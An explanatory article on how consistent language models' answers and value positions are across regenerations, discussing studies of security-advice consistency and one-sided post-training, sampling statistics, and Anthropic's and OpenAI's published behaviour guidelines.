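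All these fixes require access to the model's training. d'Aliberti and colleagues worked with finished models and found that combining answers from two models covered more correct solutions than either model covered alone, because different models converge on different solutions.

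## Advice and opinions: how far a model's character holds from one answer to the next

Requests for advice often have several sound answers, so a second reply can differ from the first without either being wrong. The second reply may also recommend a different action. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*. They chose 270 requests for advice on digital security and privacy from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and sent each one ten times to five models at their default settings. The three commercial models could also reason before answering and search the web.

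For each question, the researchers prepared a checklist of what a good answer should cover. Three judge models scored the answers out of 10 and copied out the sentences that dealt with each point. Another model compared these sentences for every pair of answers and scored how far each set implied the other. A question counted as consistently answered if the average score across the 45 pairs from its ten answers was above 0.5.

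| Model | Questions answered consistently | Average quality out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.4% | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 8.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.4% | 8.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.2% | 8.47 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 89.6% | 7.90 |

Llama 4 was the most consistent model but gave the worst advice. Its answers averaged at least 7 out of 10 on only 47% of the questions, compared with 98% for GPT-5.5. A model can give bad advice consistently, just as it can repeat the same factual error.

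The percentages probably understate how often two answers conflict. If seven of the ten answers recommend one thing and three recommend the opposite, 24 pairs agree and 21 conflict. If agreeing pairs score 0.9 and conflicting pairs 0.1, the average is 0.53 and the question still counts as consistent. But a low score doesn't always mean a contradiction, because a short answer doesn't imply the extra details in a longer one.

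In one example, a user asked whether a site is safe if it uses HTTPS, the encrypted connection that browsers often mark with a padlock. One answer said that HTTPS guarantees encryption and a valid certificate for the site's domain name. The other said that it guarantees only encryption. The first is more accurate. Kim and colleagues attribute both answers to Claude Opus 4.7 and report quality scores of at least 9 for each, although their appendix says the examples came from outside the 270-question test. Both answers mentioned that scammers use HTTPS too and recommended checking the domain name carefully, so a user who followed either would have done much the same thing despite the technical contradiction.

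A milder disagreement could matter more in practice. When asked twice for the recommended file permissions in Linux, Gemini gave the same defaults both times, and those defaults let other accounts on the computer read the files. Only one answer added stricter settings for private data, so someone who got the other answer might unknowingly leave private files open to those accounts.

Whether a model declines a borderline request can also vary from one draw to the next.

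### A changed position or a changed character

A model's character is the pattern across its answers, such as what it prioritizes and how frank or cautious it is. The two HTTPS answers show the same character. In both, the model politely corrects the user's mistake, explains the risk and offers to help look at the site.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to tell a friend that the friend's business plan is weak. "Tell them, but start with what works" and "Be honest, and be gentle about it" give the same advice in different words. "Say nothing unless they ask" is different advice, but it could come from the same character if that character values both honesty and kindness and the two weigh about equally in this case. A small difference in wording early in the reply may then determine which advice it gives. Advice to praise the plan in return for a share of the business would be harder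 to explain as a close call between honesty and kindness.

So a changed answer to one difficult question is weak evidence that a model's character is unstable. Testing its character requires asking many different questions. Regenerating the answer to a single question many times tests how firmly the model holds one position.

### Training a model to take sides

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, October 2026) examined a model's default view, the position it takes when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular perspective. The study used 2,953 everyday dilemmas, each with two reasonable options that reflect opposing cultural values. One is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, and another is whether to challenge a team leader or defer to them.

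The dilemmas cover six pairs of opposing values. The researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side of each pair, making 12 copies. They kept 1,536 questions out of training, including every question about work or family. They used these to test which option the model favoured by default, whether it would choose each side's option when told to answer from that side, and whether it could recognise which option fitted which side. To pass either of the last two tests on a question, the model had to get both sides right.

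The table shows averages across 12 copies of Llama 3.1, each first trained to imitate one side's answers and then trained only to recognise both sides. The default starts at 50% because there is one copy for each side of every pair.

| | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favours the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
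| Recognises which option fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The training made the model favour one side even on work and family, topics it had not been trained on. It also left the model almost unable to choose the other side on request. When it failed, it usually also failed to recognise the right option, so it wasn't simply refusing to follow the instruction. Practice at recognising the right option restored this ability, but the model still favoured the same side by default. Some of the recovery may have come from practice with the format, since the recognition prompts closely resembled the instructions to take a side.

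Training with a reward model had a similar effect when the KL penalty was weak. The models favoured the trained side on 52% of questions with β at 0.2 (Dierking and colleagues use the inverse, 5) and on 92% with β at 0.001. These figures are rougher, because many of the tuned models gave little probability to either answer letter.

Even when the training comparisons favoured one side on 75% of questions and the other on the rest, the default reached 93% at the weakest penalty. The reward model had learned the majority side as a general rule and gave it the higher score on most questions. With a 55/45 split, the default reached 70%.

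Context worked better when the models answered in their own words. A judge model rated their positions from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint and 7 as full agreement with the requested side. When the instructions asked for the side the models had been trained against, the average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12, still on the requested side. So these copies could argue in prose for a view they would almost never choose when given two options.

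Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained their models towards one side, while companies train chatbots for many aims at once, so the figures don't show how one-sided any real product is. But ordinary post-training can also narrow answers about values, as it did in Olmo 3. Before any one-sided training, the model in the study gave the majority position of very liberal Democrats 82% of the time on political survey questions that divide them from very conservative Republicans.

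### What one answer shows about a "belief"

A model can have a default of 100% and still sometimes take the other side, because the measure only counts which option is more likely. If a model gave the trained option a probability of 51% on every question, it would score 100%, but regenerating its answers would change the position about half the time. Dierking and colleagues didn't draw repeated answers, so their results can't show how often this would happen.

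The paper also describes a model's view as a distribution, meaning how often its answers to a prompt express each position. Each answer is a single draw from that distribution. A model that recommends renting 60% of the time and buying 40% may give confident reasons for either recommendation.

Repeating the question in fresh chats gives a better estimate of how often a model recommends renting. If seven out of ten answers recommend it, the best estimate is 70%, with a margin of error of roughly 28 percentage points. With 100 answers, the margin falls to about 9 points. Even unanimous answers don't show that a model always gives the same advice. A model that recommends renting only 55% of the time will do so five times in a row in about one of every 20 attempts, and a model that recommends it 74% of the time will do so ten times in a row about as often.

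Repeating one prompt measures only the response to that wording. The order of the options can change a model's choice, so Dierking and colleagues presented every pair in both orders. The models' prose answers also sometimes disagreed with their multiple-choice answers. A fairer test would use several phrasings and compare the positions instead of the words. It would still measure only how often a model takes a position, leaving open whether the model has beliefs as a person does.

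### The same position for everyone, or a range of views

One view is that a chatbot should work out a considered position and give it to everyone. Two people with the same problem shouldn't get opposite advice by chance. A stable position is also easier for outsiders to examine and for a company to correct. Kim and colleagues add that conflicting security advice confuses people and can lead them to protect themselves less well. On a public forum, other members can challenge a bad answer, but a chatbot's user usually sees only one reply.

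The opposing view starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree. A chatbot that gives millions of people the same opinion could have far more influence than any single adviser, and the 75/25 experiment shows that training can make a model give the majority view almost every time. OpenAI made a related argument in *Collective alignment* (2025), that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed some of its guidance where they disagreed with it.

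Random variation is a poor way to represent that disagreement. Suppose two neighbours each ask whether to move an elderly parent into a care home, and one gets a yes and the other a no. The chatbot has expressed both views, but neither neighbour has learned that the question was close. A reply that always set out both sides would show each of them the range of views, but some people want a recommendation, and a list of considerations doesn't give them one.

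Dierking and colleagues propose letting developers choose how often each view should appear. Suppose ordinary reward training would make a model take one side 95% of the time, and the developer's target is an even split. In their theory, the best compromise gives each view $s$ a probability proportional to

$$p(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}$$

where $p$ is the result of reward training, $q$ is the target and $\alpha$ sets how much the target counts. With $\alpha$ at one half, the 95/5 split becomes about 81/19. The mix of answers within each view stays as reward training left it.

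In the practical version, they apply the target across all the questions that involve a given value. They argue that this is more natural than making a model change its stance when someone repeats a request. The model could then take the same position each time a response is regenerated, while its views varied across different questions. But a model could meet such a target by always siding with the individual on questions about work and with the group on questions about home, so nobody asking about work would see the other view. In two early tests, the method moved the spread of views closer to the target.

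The case for a model taking the same position every time is strongest where a mistake could harm the user. Nobody benefits if chance decides whether a user is told how to protect private files. On contested values, a model that consistently explains the disagreement meets most of both sides' concerns, provided it can still argue for one view when a user asks.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

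*Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, generally favors good judgment over clear rules. It says judgment adapts better to new situations, but "at some expense of predictability". Anthropic reserves firm rules for cases such as those where errors would be very serious. On contested political topics such as abortion, it wants Claude to discuss the arguments but, by default, not to share any opinion of its own.

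Anthropic in effect treats Claude's reply to the most dangerous requests as a policy for everyone who might send the same message. Claude should withhold serious help with making dangerous chemicals even from someone who probably has a legitimate purpose, because the risk of also helping someone who doesn't is too high.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, still sees it as a set of principles and rules, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character.

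Under the new Spec, tone and format should adapt to each user, but the model should stay objective, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). A user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one on a guess that the user would like it. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives an example from the Spec in which a self-described committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court ruling. The model should give both sides' arguments unless the user has explicitly asked for a partisan view.

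The same policy can still produce different advice for different people. If a user comparing job offers has said predictable hours matter to them, the Spec allows the model to use that preference, as long as it states the assumption and lets the user correct it. Another user with the same offers but different priorities might get the opposite recommendation, and both users could see why.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. Occasional failures are hard to notice from a single chat. If a model breaks a rule in one answer out of 100, a user who asks twice has a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but if a million people each ask once, about 10,000 of them get an answer that breaks it.
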